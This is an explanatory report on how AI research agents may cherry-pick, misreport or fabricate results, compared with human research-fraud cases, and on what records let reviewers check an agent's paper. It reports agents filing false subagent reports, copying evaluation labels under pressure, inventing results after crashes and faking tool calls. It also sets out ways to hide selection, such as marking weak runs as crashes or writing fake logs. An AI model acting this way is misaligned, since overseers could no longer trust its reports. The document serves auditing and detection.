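Kirgis and colleagues saw different behaviour in the personas and tabular-data projects. Before the experiments, seven of the eleven collaborators they asked, who work on AI research, evaluation and policy, expected the agent to cherry-pick or p-hack (try different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result). Four expected it to misreport an experiment. Instead, the agents started with their more marketable claims and gave them up in favour of negative results. The main agent caught five false reports from subagents, but false reporting is a different fault from selecting results. In a third run with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent registered its hypotheses and reported a negative finding.

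An agent that drops a claim after a failed test isn't cherry-picking, but it can settle on a negative result too easily. In the tabular-data project, the agent considered six approaches and rejected each within 14 hours, using small tests that might have missed a real effect, before it wrote its negative paper. Some of Kirgis's collaborators thought this resembled reward hacking, which means exploiting the way a result is scored. Kirgis and colleagues didn't count it as reward hacking because their definition required an unsupported marketable claim. The agents also gave too much weight to the most lenient of several AI reviewers and, in their final reports, cited its recommendation to accept early drafts, though they did not hide their own reviewer's "Weak Reject".

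The two studies' findings may differ because their agents had different goals. An agent in InnovationEval had to match a measured gain, so a lucky run brought it closer to its goal. The agents in the personas and tabular-data projects wrote papers for expert reviewers, and a higher number in a table would not have helped them much. But the studies also used different tasks and setups, and both were small.

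*Identical Runs, Different Results* summarises an experiment that gives some evidence that pressure matters. A user who saw only the score on a public evaluation file pushed the agent, round after round, to raise it. Across 34 tasks and 13 agents, the researchers found 403 runs in which the agent raised the public score through shortcuts, mostly by copying the public labels or training on them. Agents under more pressure took shortcuts earlier, and explicitly telling them not to use the labels mostly prevented this. Misusing labels is different from picking among honest runs, so the experiment is only indirect evidence that pressure leads to cherry-picking.

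Judges who read finished submissions may also miss selective reporting. In the *Into the Unknown* benchmark, the judge found it in just 5% of the checks, but could compare each paper only with the files the agent had submitted.

### Leaderboards and peer review

People select their best results too. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, studied Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Some companies could test several private variants of a model there and publish only the score they liked. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private variants that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4. If 27 variants were equally good, the highest score would be expected to be about two standard deviations above the average score. In practice the variants differ, and a company has good reason to release the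 best one. The leaderboard's operators disputed parts of the analysis.

Here the leaderboard's operator had the complete list of tests, and the public did not. An outside service that receives every attempt can report how many there were, even when the participant would prefer not to disclose the number.

Peer review has the same problem when developers use it to show that an AI system can do research. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a developer can submit many cheap AI-written papers, announce the acceptances and never mention the rejections. Acceptance also depends heavily on luck. In 2014 and 2021, the NeurIPS conference had two committees judge the same papers, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. If each paper has a 20% chance of acceptance, ten submissions have an 89% chance of at least one acceptance.

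An announcement is much more informative if it includes the number of submissions. The developers of AI Scientist-v2, a successor to Sakana AI's system, sent three papers to a workshop in 2025, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. A reader who knows about all three can see that this was one success in three attempts, at a workshop with noisy reviews.

### An evaluation that published every run

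*Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (Nguyen, 2026) shows what full disclosure can look like. Nguyen built a test kit for a competition in which participants design coding agents around Gemma 4, a family of open-weight models. The organisers accept one submission a day, and the public leaderboard shows the share of 58 hidden tasks that the agent solved. The standard deviation of one such score is about 1.5 tasks. A team that submitted the same agent on twenty days could expect its best score to be 2.8 tasks, or nearly 5 percentage points, above its average.

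Nguyen released 9,660 rows of agent runs. They include the 4,620 runs of one planned experiment and 5,024 further runs, made with 37 agent configurations in 31 sessions. A run that hit a limit or ended without a solution counts as unsolved and stays in the data.

The list changes how a reader interprets the best results. Six configurations of an agent based on the largest model solved between 37 and 44 of the same 70 tasks, and Nguyen detected no difference between any pair. All six had the same outcome on 45 tasks, so only 25 separated them. If each configuration had had an independent 50% chance of solving each of those 25, the six totals would typically have spread over about six tasks, close to the actual spread of seven. Someone who saw only the top two figures of a leaderboard might conclude that the best configuration was clearly stronger.

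Nguyen also tested three changes to a smaller agent in two stages. Nguyen first screened each change on a small set of tasks, then gave the promising ones a single test on new tasks, with a rule for passing that was fixed beforehand. All three had led their screens, by 1.0 to 6.2 points, but on the new tasks the gains were −0.35, −0.39 and +4.10 points, and none passed. The third gain might be real, but its p-value, the probability of a gain at least that large by chance if the change did nothing, was 0.0405, and the rule required 0.025.

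If Nguyen had published only the screens, they would have shown three improvements out of three. The unchanged agent's score also changed by 1.17 points when Nguyen reran it on the same 128 tasks. Across eight runs, 83 of those tasks were never solved and 10 were solved every time, so all the variation came from the other 35.

The release has limits. The selection was not entirely blind, because Nguyen already had the unchanged agent's results on 24 of the screening tasks. Nguyen withheld the prompts and agent files while the competition was running, so readers can recalculate every figure but can't rerun those agents. AI agents wrote the kit and the analysis, and other AI agents checked them. You can't tell from a published list alone whether it contains every run, although a launcher that registers each run before it starts would make omissions harder.

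### Tuning or cherry-picking?

Trying many settings and keeping the best is a normal part of machine learning, and often the only way to make a method work. Tuning and cherry-picking can look identical in a run list, since both can produce twenty runs with one selected. Several other facts in the record help tell them apart.

| What to look at | Points to tuning | Points to cherry-picking |
|---|---|---|
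| Data behind the choice | Validation data; the reported score comes from test data used once, afterwards | The test data that also produced the reported score |
| Time of the rule for choosing | Before the first result | After the results, or never written down |
| Number of attempts in the paper | Stated | Missing |
| Effort spent on the old method | A comparable number of attempts | One run with default settings |
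| A fresh run of the winner | Scores about the same | Falls back towards the average |

No single row is enough to show that results were cherry-picked. A careful researcher may forget to state the number of attempts, and an agent may tune on test data in good faith because nobody set aside a validation set. The reported score is too high in both cases, whatever the intention.

*Identical Runs, Different Results* shows that choosing the best of several attempts can bring a real gain. The researchers simulated a team that makes three attempts at the flight-delay task, rejects any that break the data rules, and keeps the one with the best score on the evaluation data. On a million flights that no agent had seen, the median score of the chosen attempt was 0.0081 AUC higher than that of a single attempt. This is close to the gain expected from taking the best of three, about 0.85 × 0.0107, or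 0.0091. The variation here came mostly from differences between the agents' programs, and a better program stays better on new data.

The gain applies to the program the team ended up with. If the team used the selected score to claim that the agent usually performs this well, the claim would be off by about the same 0.0081. So a reader should check whether a claim is about one trained model, for which selection on separate data is fair, or about a method, for which the average over all attempts is the relevant figure.

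New data also has to resemble the data the team will use the model on. The delivered models kept only a third of their improvement over the starting program when the researchers scored them on flights from the following year. A perfect record of how the models were chosen would not have prevented this loss.

Taking the highest score can also favour runs that broke the rules. In the second of the study's three experiments, 10 of 312 runs broke the data rules, for example by training on the labelled evaluation file, and these included the seven highest-scoring runs. The best score was 0.8293 overall and 0.7695 among runs that followed the rules. Anyone choosing a winner therefore has to check compliance first and still count the rejected runs as attempts.

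Some researchers disclose how they selected their results. *InnoGym* (2025), a benchmark of how innovative agents are, runs each configuration three times and reports the best score among runs with a valid submission. A reader can allow for the gain from taking the best of three, which is about 0.85 standard deviations. However, less reliable configurations have fewer valid runs to choose from, and those with only one gain nothing from selection. To make the comparison fair, the results table would need to include the number of valid runs for each entry.

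An evaluation plan in *The Agentic Scientist* (2026), for comparing algorithms that train neural networks, requires researchers to set the budget and settings of the standard algorithm before they start searching for a better one. Once the search has produced a candidate, they freeze it and rerun the training from scratch on test problems kept sealed until then. This prevents a lucky intermediate result from carrying over into the final score.

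### What a run list can miss

The simplest way to hide a run is to never log it. A tamper-evident log can expose a deleted entry, but not a run that the agent made on a machine the tracker doesn't cover.

An agent can also put many attempts inside one run. A version of `train.py` could train the classifier with twenty seeds, save the best model and print only its accuracy. The list would then contain one run and one score. The duration might reveal this, since one training takes 19 minutes and twenty would take more than six hours. The code would too, but a reader who sees only one entry may have no reason to open it. An honest agent can do this without thinking of it as selection, because many training programs save the best checkpoint (the weights at some point during training) by default. If the program compares checkpoints on the test reviews, every run selects its model using the test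 data.

The attempts can also be nested. In the flight-delay study, each agent could run up to 40 experiments before delivering one program. A team that then chooses among three delivered programs has drawn on as many as 120 scores, but its list of final results has only three entries.

A subtler way to remove bad results is to label them as crashes. Suppose the agent marks the three weakest of the ten runs in the earlier table, with seeds 13, 15 and 18, as failures and averages the other seven. The mean accuracy rises from 84.3% to 84.6%, and the agent can write in the paper that "three runs failed and were excluded". A reader would have to check the exit codes and the last lines of the logs to see whether the programs really crashed. It is also suspicious if the excluded runs were already behind the others at the last point where all ten reported a score.

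Real failures also need a rule, because they are often linked to the method's quality. A training run whose loss grows until the numbers overflow shows that the method is unstable, so leaving it out makes the method look better than it is, even if the exclusion is honest. The evaluation plan in *The Agentic Scientist* forbids dropping failed seeds and recalculating the average. It also separates runs that used up their budget normally from runs that broke down, so nobody can move a run from one group to the other after seeing its score.

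Cherry-picking is easier to detect if the agent doesn't label its own results. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), several agents take turns improving training programs. An external evaluator measures every submitted trial, assigns its status, and adds the score, timing and any failure to a shared record that later agents read. The agents can edit the training program but not the part that measures it. An agent could still test an idea privately before submitting it, and the record would not include that test.

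Choices made within a single analysis leave even fewer traces. The predictions file of run-042 contains one answer for each of the 1,000 test reviews. From this file alone, an agent could calculate accuracy for short reviews, long reviews, reviews with or without spelling mistakes, and many other groups. If it tests twenty groups in which the new classifier has no real advantage, and each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰), assuming the tests are independent. The paper could then report a significant improvement on one of those groups, such as long reviews. The run list would show a single run, and the reported number would trace to a real calculation on real predictions.

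The trajectory is more useful here than the run list because it contains all twenty accuracies, whether the agent calculated them with separate commands or printed them in a table from a single script. It can't show which one the agent would have chosen if the scores had been different.

The review of the personas paper shows how difficult this is. Kirgis and colleagues had found no hidden experiments, but David Africa, who reviewed the paper as an author of the human study, wrote that the results seemed "clearly a result of post hoc choices", meaning choices made after the agent had seen the data. He also thought that the five main traits looked hand-picked, and the agent's own final review had called them "the friendliest possible case". Nothing was missing from the record, but judging whether the agent had chosen the traits because they suited its conclusion required knowing which other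 traits a fair test would have included. A list of completed runs doesn't contain the experiments that the agent never considered.

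## What have missing raw data and lab records proved in fraud cases?

A reader who suspects that an agent reported only its best runs can ask for the full list of runs, but if the files no longer exist, the reader has to decide what their absence means. Investigators of human research have faced this problem for decades. In the best-known cases, missing records kept them from confirming a result, which was often enough for a retraction, but findings of fraud mostly rested on records that had survived.

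### Jan Hendrik Schön: the drafts that survived

Around 2000, Jan Hendrik Schön, a physicist at Bell Labs, reported that organic materials could work as superconductors, lasers and single-molecule transistors. Other groups could not reproduce the results. In 2002, physicists noticed that figures in different papers looked suspiciously alike, and Bell Labs appointed a committee of five scientists to investigate.

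Beasley, Datta and colleagues (2002) describe in *Report of the Investigation Committee on the Possibility of Scientific Misconduct* how they asked for the raw data files behind some of Schön's papers. Schön had deleted nearly all of them, reportedly because his old computer lacked memory. He had not kept systematic laboratory records, no working device was left to test, and the equipment used for the key experiments no longer gave the same results. He had done almost all of the work alone, and no colleague had witnessed any of the most important results. The committee therefore could not directly confirm or refute his claims.

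The evidence against Schön came from electronic drafts he had not deleted, which still contained the processed data behind the papers' figures. One figure showed how the electrical resistance of a plastic, polythiophene, fell with temperature at several densities of electric charge. Physics Today's *Investigation Finds that One Lucent Physicist Engaged in Scientific Misconduct* (2002) reports that the committee found two of the curves were the same data. Dividing one by 3.96 gave the other, except at a single point. In another paper, part of a curve came from a formula, and Schön told the committee that he had thought a smoother curve "would look much better". In a third, he would have needed about 5,000 measurements to get results as regular as those he reported.

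The committee examined 24 allegations and found misconduct in 16. Six others were troubling, but the evidence was not compelling, and two had no clear connection to a publication. Beasley and colleagues wrote that the failure to keep raw data made the problem worse, but they based their findings on the duplicated and invented curves. Schön maintained that he had observed the effects, but without raw data, devices or witnesses, nobody could test that claim.

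Bell Labs' managers had heard about problems with the work months earlier and attributed them to sloppiness and poor record-keeping. After the scandal, the company required researchers to archive their computer files and to strike out old text instead of overwriting it. Kady's notebook in the K-Dense assistant handles corrections the same way.

### Michael LaCour: a dataset with no survey behind it

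In 2014, the journal *Science* published a study by Michael LaCour, a graduate student at the University of California, Los Angeles, and Donald Green, a political scientist. The study reported that a conversation of about 20 minutes with a gay canvasser made voters feel warmer towards gay people for more than a year. The posted dataset contained repeated survey answers from 11,948 voters.

LaCour had posted data, but the original survey files behind it were missing. *Irregularities in LaCour (2014)* (Broockman, Kalla and Aronow, 2015) describes how Broockman and Kalla tried to extend the study and got far fewer responses than LaCour had reported. They called the survey firm they believed had done the work. The firm said it did not know the project, had never employed the person they asked for, and could not perform many of the procedures in the paper.

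In the posted data, voters had rated their feelings towards gay men and lesbians from 0 to 100. LaCour's voters all supposedly lived in Los Angeles County, but their first answers had almost the same distribution as those in a 2012 national survey to which LaCour had access. The cumulative distributions never differed by more than 0.9 percentage points. Even the distribution for Californians in the national survey differed from that of LaCour's voters by up to 6 points.

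The later survey rounds looked like the first one with random noise added. In one control group, 231 of 1,203 voters chose exactly 50 in the first round, as people often do on such scales, but only 34 of 1,039 did in the second. Broockman and colleagues took the national survey, added normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 8.4, and cut off the results at 0 and 100. A statistical test could not distinguish their simulation from one of LaCour's follow-up rounds.

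They wrote that no single irregularity proved anything, and based their case on the number of irregularities and on a simple procedure that reproduced nearly all of them.

After LaCour's adviser learned of Green's concerns, she asked LaCour for the raw survey data. He told her that he had accidentally deleted it, according to an account reproduced by Cramer (2015). In his retraction letter, quoted in the online discussion *Can a single conversation change minds on divisive social issues*, Green wrote that nobody could trace the answers to any source files at Qualtrics, whose software had supposedly collected them. He added that a Qualtrics representative had examined the Qualtrics account and found no evidence of a deletion.

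A student can lose a file by accident, so the missing copy at the university proved little. The missing files at Qualtrics were stronger evidence, because a company that had collected thousands of answers should have had some trace of them. iMediaEthics' *Mike LaCour responds to Fabrication Claims against Same-Sex Marriage Study* reports that LaCour called this part of Green's account implausible, but *Science* still retracted the paper.

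### Surgisphere: data that nobody else could see

In May 2020, *The Lancet* published a study of about 96,000 hospital patients with covid-19. It linked the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine to more deaths and heart-rhythm problems. The data came from Surgisphere, a small analytics company whose founder, Sapan Desai, was one of the study's four authors. A paper on blood-pressure drugs in the *New England Journal of Medicine* also used Surgisphere's data.

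After other researchers questioned the figures, Desai's three co-authors on the *Lancet* paper commissioned an independent review, with his consent. The reviewers wanted to find out where the database came from, check that it was complete, and repeat the analyses. *Thank you, James Watson. Thank you, Peter Ellis* (2020) reprints the co-authors' statement that Surgisphere refused to hand over the full dataset and its contracts with clients. The BMJ reported that the company said this would violate confidentiality agreements.

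Three of the four authors asked *The Lancet* to retract the paper, saying they could "no longer vouch for the veracity of the primary data sources", according to The Scientist's *Lancet Retracts Surgisphere's Study on Hydroxychloroquine*. They did not say that the patients were invented, and the refusal to share the data could not have shown that. It did show that the three had put their names to data they could not check.

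In *Learning from a retraction* (2020), the editors of the Lancet Group announced that their author declarations would require more than one author to have directly accessed and verified the data. A journal could apply the same rule to research done by AI agents and ask which people had opened the run records.

### The MIT paper: a verdict without published evidence

In November 2024, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), posted a paper about an AI tool in the laboratory of a large US company. The Decoder's *MIT says a high-profile AI productivity study used data that cannot be* summarises the paper's claims that the company employed over 1,000 researchers and that teams with the tool discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents than teams without it. The paper attracted wide attention before any journal had accepted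 it.

In *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025), MIT announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" in a preprint. Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two MIT economists thanked in a footnote to the paper, had reported their concerns to the university. MIT asked the preprint server to mark the paper as withdrawn because the author had not done so himself.

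Student privacy law and MIT policy prevented the university from publishing the outcome of its review, so the public doesn't know which records the reviewers requested, which were missing, or whether the company ever supplied any data. The statement is a strong reason not to rely on the paper, but it doesn't show what kind of gap in the records justified the decision.

### Thereza Imanishi-Kari: when messy notebooks looked like fraud

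Poor records led investigators in the opposite direction in the case of the immunologist Thereza Imanishi-Kari. In 1986, she and five co-authors, including the Nobel laureate David Baltimore, published a paper in *Cell* reporting that inserting a gene into mice changed the antibodies their own genes produced. Margot O'Toole, a young researcher in Imanishi-Kari's laboratory, found notebook pages that did not seem to match the paper.

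Scientists at two universities and a National Institutes of Health (NIH) panel found errors but no misconduct. Congress then asked the US Secret Service, which normally examines forged documents and currency, to analyse the notebooks. In 1994, the Office of Research Integrity (ORI), which oversees misconduct cases in federally funded health research, concluded that Imanishi-Kari had fabricated data and proposed barring her from federal funding for ten years.

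Thereza Imanishi-Kari appealed the charges brought by the Office of Research Integrity (ORI). Two members of the Departmental Appeals Board and an independent scientist held a six-week hearing and examined more than 70 original notebooks. They concluded that ORI had not proved any of its charges (*Thereza Imanishi-Kari, Ph.D., DAB No. 1582*, 1996).

The forensic work relied on the wrong assumption that Imanishi-Kari's notebook was a chronological record made during the experiments. She had organised the pages over several months and bound them much later, so differences in ink or paper were weak evidence of fabrication. The examiners also compared her notebook with others that were not a fair standard.

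ORI's statistical analysis had similar problems. Its experts looked for patterns that should not occur by chance, but they did not show that the experiments would produce the randomness they expected. One expert testified that he would not conclude from the statistics alone that the data were fabricated.

The panel then asked what anyone would have gained from fraud. Most of the disputed data did not appear in the paper, and many of the disputed results were conflicting or odd and would have drawn attention to problems. ORI could not explain some of the anomalies any better by fabrication than by ordinary error. Broockman and colleagues, in contrast, had a procedure that reproduced LaCour's anomalies. This is the most useful difference between the two cases, because both sets of accusers relied on many small irregularities that proved nothing individually.

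The panel refused to hold Imanishi-Kari's incomplete explanations against her, because an innocent person might not remember which printer she had used years before. The Secret Service's own records also had gaps. Some plates from its ink analysis had broken or faded, and one examiner had relied on notes he called "cryptic".

People who judge an agent's files could repeat the Secret Service's mistake. If an agent tidies its log at the end of a project, or someone copies the folder to a new machine, every file may be dated long after the runs. A reader who expects the log to have been written during the runs could take those dates as a sign of fabrication.

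### What happens when editors ask for raw data

Fraud cases are rare and unusual. Two editors have measured what happens when a journal asks for raw data from ordinary authors.

Tsuyoshi Miyakawa, editor-in-chief of the journal *Molecular Brain*, reported in *No raw data, no science* (2020) that he had handled 180 manuscripts since early 2017 and had asked for raw data for 41 of them before he would send them to reviewers.

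| What happened | Manuscripts |
|---|---|
| The authors withdrew the paper without supplying the data | 21 |
| The authors replied, but Miyakawa rejected the paper because the data were insufficient | 19 |
| The authors supplied sufficient data | 1 |

Miyakawa suspects that some of the missing data never existed. His figures can't show how often, because withdrawing a paper and sending it to a less demanding journal is also the easiest option for an honest author with disorganized files. He also chose the 41 manuscripts himself, so the share of all submissions with missing raw data could be much lower than 40 out of 41. But even a much lower share would mean that missing raw data is common in ordinary research, and that treating every case as fraud would mean accusing many honest people.

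John Carlisle, an anaesthetist and an editor of the journal *Anaesthesia*, studied how much raw data helps in detecting false data in trials. In *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (2021), he examined 526 trials submitted between February 2017 and March 2020. He had a spreadsheet with a row for each patient for 153 of them, but only the manuscript's summaries for the other 373. He looked for signs such as repeated blocks of rows, impossible values, wrong calculations and material copied from published work. He called a trial a "zombie" if he thought false data had fatally damaged it.

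| | Trials | With false data | Zombie trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| With individual patient data | 153 | 67 (44%) | 40 (26%) |
| Without | 373 | 6 (2%) | 3 (1%) |

The journal requested spreadsheets partly because of suspicion and partly because of the country a trial came from, so the 44% can't be applied to the 373 trials without spreadsheets. At that rate, about 163 of them would contain false data, compared with the six that Carlisle found. The true number is probably in between. Carlisle made every judgement himself and knew which trials had spreadsheets, so another editor might have reached different totals.

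Still, selection alone can't easily explain a gap this wide. Averages and other summary figures hide most signs of fabrication, which are visible only in the individual rows. The study also shows that people submit spreadsheets of false data when an editor demands them, so a file doesn't guarantee that an experiment took place.

### When US rules count a missing record as evidence

The US Public Health Service, which includes the NIH, has rules on misconduct in the research it funds. North Memorial's *Research Misconduct Policy* (2026), a hospital's version of those rules, defines fabrication as "making up data or results and recording or reporting them".

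According to Bloomberg Law's *Investigating Allegations of Research Fraud*, the burden of proof is on the institution or ORI, which has to show that misconduct is more probable than not. It also has to show that the researcher departed significantly from accepted practice and acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. The accused has to prove any defence they raise, but investigators must give due weight to credible evidence of honest error.

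In September 2024, the Department of Health and Human Services revised its rules to narrow the conditions under which missing records count as evidence of misconduct. Institutions have had to follow the revised rules since January 2026.

| What happened to the records | 2005 rules | 2024 rules |
|---|---|---|
| The researcher knowingly destroyed them after learning of the allegation | Evidence | Evidence |
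| The researcher destroyed them before anyone made an allegation | Evidence, if the researcher acted at least recklessly and departed significantly from accepted practice | Not listed |
| The researcher could have kept them but did not | Evidence, under the same conditions | Not listed |
| The researcher claims to have them but refuses to provide them | Evidence, under the same conditions | Evidence |

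Even when missing records count as evidence, the institution still has to prove the rest of its case. Under the 2024 rules, a researcher who claimed to have the data but refused to hand it over, as Surgisphere did, would create evidence against himself. A researcher in Schön's position would not, if he had deleted the files to save space before anyone complained.

The case of Ariel Fernandez, a former Rice University professor, is a recent example of such a refusal, although the charges predate the new rules. According to the Departmental Appeals Board's *Office of Research Integrity, DAB CR6690* (2025), it began in 2009, when a graduate student editing a manuscript moved an image in a PowerPoint file and found a different one underneath that did not support the paper's hypothesis. He then discovered that other figures were copies from unrelated publications.

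Investigators asked Fernandez for the original data on six compounds that he claimed someone had made. He answered that scientists at the drug company Eli Lilly had done the experiments and that confidentiality agreements prevented him from sharing the data. He did not name anyone responsible for the work, and he threatened to sue if the university told people at Lilly about the investigation. The university's panel reasoned that if Lilly's scientists had done the work as a favour and let him publish it, they could do him the smaller favour of confirming it. It concluded that one of the compounds had probably never been made.

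In this case the missing data did count against the researcher, but the university also had the copied images, the emails and mirrored hard drives. Its panel stressed that it could reach most of its conclusions from hard evidence. In May 2025, an administrative judge recommended barring Fernandez from federal funding for 15 years.

### A missing log: lost, never saved or never produced

If the log of run-042 is missing, the agent may have deleted it, never saved it, or never run the experiment. The three explanations leave different traces elsewhere:

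| Explanation | Traces a reader might find |
|---|---|
| Lost | An entry in the experiment tracker, a delete command in the trajectory, time on the GPU invoice |
| Never saved | A launch command and its printed output in the trajectory, and code with no line that writes a log |
| Never produced | No launch command, no output and no GPU time |

The trajectory and the invoice serve the same purpose as Qualtrics's records in the LaCour case. Someone other than the author holds them, and they should contain some trace of the work if it took place.

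How much a missing log should worry a reader depends mainly on how often the logs of genuine runs go missing. Suppose that before looking, a reader thinks there is a 5% chance that no run produced the 84.1%. If an invented result never has a log, the chance after finding no log is

chance of invention = 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95 × m)

where m is the share of genuine runs whose logs are missing. With invented values of m, the result changes dramatically:

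| How the project keeps logs | m | Chance that no run produced the number |
|---|---|---|
| The agent saves a log when it thinks of it | 60% | 8% |
| The training script always saves one, without a backup | 10% | 34% |
| The harness sends every log to a separate store | 1% | 84% |

In the first project, the missing log barely changes anything. In the third, it is strong evidence, although a reader should still check whether the recorder failed or the run took place on a machine the recorder didn't cover. Projects that log by default have more complete records, and gaps in those records are stronger evidence. For the same reason, a gap would have been less suspicious in a laboratory in 1986, when many researchers kept loose pages, than in a system that saves every command automatically.

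A project can reduce m further by requiring in advance that logs be kept. The Imanishi-Kari panel mentioned an earlier case in which a federal rule to keep records for three years supported an inference from missing data. Without such a rule, an agent that deletes old logs to free disk space has done nothing unusual.

### No memory to question and no career to lose

Investigators of human fraud learn a lot from interviews. The Rice panel noted that Fernandez kept changing his account of who had done the experiments, which damaged his credibility. Schön admitted nearly all of his questionable practices only when the committee confronted him with documents.

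These methods work badly with an agent, which doesn't remember the run and can only generate a new answer from the saved files. The answer may differ each time even if the run was genuine, and the same files can lead the model to repeat a wrong explanation, so neither contradictions nor consistency reveals much. The saved trajectory is the only substitute for a witness. Nobody had a comparable record for the most important of Schön's results.

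Arguments about motive don't apply well to agents either. The Imanishi-Kari panel found it illogical that someone would invent messy data on minor points. But the coding agents in *MLR-Bench* filled in plausible results when an experiment crashed, and some of those results may well have concerned minor points. A reader therefore can't rule out invention just because an agent had nothing to gain. An agent also has no reputation to protect, so the threat of dismissal or a funding ban doesn't deter it.

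Under the US rules, a finding of misconduct requires a person who acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, so the question of misconduct falls on the people who launched the agent and submitted its paper. Fernandez tried to blame the graduate student for the false images. The Rice panel replied that a project leader is responsible for the data his group publishes, and treated the excuse as an admission of a different kind of misconduct. A researcher who blames an agent for made-up data could expect a similar answer, though no published decision under the 2024 rules seems to have addressed this yet.

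The Schön committee cleared all of his co-authors of misconduct, but found no accepted standard for how much a co-author should check. It suggested that co-authors endorse a paper's validity by signing it. People who sign an agent's paper are in a similar position, except that they can usually get a record of every step with little effort, which makes it harder for them to argue that they had to rely on trust.

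### Raw data that an agent can invent

Fabricating raw data takes a person time and skill, and even Fernandez, who copied images from other papers, left traces that a student could find. But an agent can write a file with 1,000 invented predictions in a few seconds. If it copies the correct labels from `reviews.csv` and changes 159 of them, anyone who counts will find 841 correct answers.

Carelessly invented predictions can be detected in the same way as LaCour's noise. If the agent chooses at random which reviews to get wrong, the 163 errors in the run-041 file will be unrelated to the 159 in the run-042 file, and on average about 26 reviews will be wrong in both (163 × 159 ÷ 1,000). Two genuine classifiers trained on the same data would normally share many more errors, because both would tend to misclassify the same sarcastic or contradictory reviews. An agent that knew about this test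 could copy most of the errors from one file to the next, so passing it is only weak evidence that the predictions are real.

This changes how much we can conclude from a complete folder. Suppose again that a result has a 5% chance of being invented and that the harness loses only 1% of logs. If invented results never had a log, finding one would reduce the chance of invention to zero. If the agent wrote a convincing fake log for half of its invented results, finding one would reduce the chance only to about 2.6%. Real agents have already done something similar, as METR found faked tool calls in their transcripts. A log from a store that the agent can't write to is therefore much stronger evidence than a log in the agent's own folder, even if the two files are identical.

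If the code and data have survived, someone who doubts run-042 can repeat it, and a similar score would support the published figure even if the original log is gone. Physics and survey research lack this advantage. Schön's devices were gone, and nobody could interview LaCour's voters again if they had never existed. Imanishi-Kari offered for years to let sceptics repeat her experiments, but as far as the appeals panel knew, nobody accepted.

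A rerun can't show whether the agent did the experiment the first time, because a lucky guess would also match its result. Reruns are also expensive for large projects, such as Safdar and Saadeldin's. If the experiment depended on a hosted model that the provider has since withdrawn, the reader is in almost the same position as the Schön committee and can examine only the files that happened to survive.

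## What record should be handed over with an agent's paper?

Anyone who examines a paper years later can usually work only with the files its authors handed over. For an agent's paper, that could be a PDF alone, which gives a reviewer almost nothing to check, or every file on the machine where the agent worked, which could take weeks to read.

### What a reviewer could use

A useful package for the 84.2% paper might look like this (an invented example):

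```
README.md           what each file is for, and where to start
paper.pdf
numbers.csv         every reported number, with the runs behind it
runs.csv            every run, including crashes and discarded attempts
reproduce.sh        recalculates the paper's numbers from the predictions
environment/        package versions, container hash, GPU and driver
code/               the repository with its history
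data/reviews.csv
runs/run-042/       configuration, log, predictions (same for each run)
trajectory/         the agent's steps and the harness's own log
hashes.txt          SHA-256 hash of every other file
```

A reviewer with five minutes can look up 84.2% in `numbers.csv`, find the three runs and check the figure with `reproduce.sh`. Retraining all three classifiers takes a GPU and an hour. The trajectory is for questions the other files don't answer, such as why a run stopped after two minutes.

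The launcher or harness, not the agent, should write `runs.csv` and `hashes.txt`.

### What research systems release

Few systems release all of this, as the survey of 24 research systems by Ding and colleagues shows.

| Released or disclosed | Systems | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 20 | 83% |
| Prompts | 17 | 71% |
| How the reported result was selected | 16 | 67% |
| Seeds or execution traces | 9 | 38% |

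A system counted in the last row if it released either seeds or traces, so fewer than 38% may have released both. The AI Scientist released its code, prompts, seeds and traces, but Jr. AI Scientist released only its code.

Two of the 24 systems are older than language-model agents. Excluding them, the share for seeds or traces is 41%, so these two systems don't explain the gap. The shares are still uncertain because each system accounts for about four percentage points and one person did most of the classification. A second person reclassified ten systems using only their abstracts, and agreed with the first on released material for nine of them but on selection for only six. The 67% for selection is therefore less certain than the other figures.

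Ding and colleagues didn't test whether the released code runs. They also classified each system once, so a system that published traces for a few showcase papers would count the same as one that publishes them with every paper.

### Three platforms, twenty prompts

Brueckner and colleagues examined the files that agents deliver. In July 2026, they gave twenty research prompts to their own assistant, K-Dense BYOK, and to two commercial platforms, Anthropic's Claude Science and Phylo's Biomni Lab. Each platform received each prompt once, without follow-up messages. The team left the output folders unchanged and used a program to check which items each one contained.

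| Item | K-Dense BYOK | Claude Science | Biomni Lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record of the software environment | 20 of 20 | None | None |
| Command that regenerates the results | Most | None | A few |
| List of files with hashes | Rare | None | None |

The main reports and the machine-readable results did not differ in this way, so a reader who looked only at those would not have noticed that one folder was much easier to check than another.

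K-Dense BYOK and Claude Science both ran Claude Opus 4.8, so the model alone can't explain the difference between them. K-Dense BYOK sets up a Python environment in every working folder, which helped the agent describe its environment. However, the agent wrote these environment records itself, outside the application's provenance log. The program checked only whether a record existed, not whether its version numbers were right.

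The comparison also measures what agents deliver when nobody asks for a record. The first prompt, for example, requires a ranked table of compounds and mutations, a structural explanation and a list of uncertainties, but not package versions. Adding a sentence to the prompt that requested a record might have closed much of the gap.

An AI judge, Grok 4.5, then scored every folder. For research execution, which covers how easily someone could regenerate and trace the work, K-Dense BYOK earned 64.5% of the points, Biomni Lab 38.3% and Claude Science 26.0%. For scientific quality, the scores in the same order were 86.0%, 64.9% and 74.8%.

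These scores are weaker evidence than the inventory. Brueckner and colleagues designed the test of their own product and wrote the scoring rules. The judge scored each folder only once and could tell from the files which platform had produced it. The inventory is harder to bias because a file is either there or not, but the same team chose what to look for.

The study also has gaps in its own record. The team did not write down which versions of K-Dense BYOK and Claude Science it tested, and Biomni Lab doesn't display a version number, so nobody can be sure of repeating the comparison on the same software. The sixty output folders are available only on request.

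### A record that stays inside the application

Claude Science scored zero for environment records even though it does keep them. Anthropic advertised "auditable artifacts" in Anthropic's *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available* (2026). An artifact is a file that Claude saves into a project, such as a figure or a table. According to Anthropic's documentation, every saved version has a provenance panel with five tabs:

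- the conversation around the moment of saving
- a script that reproduces the file
- a log of every command that ran
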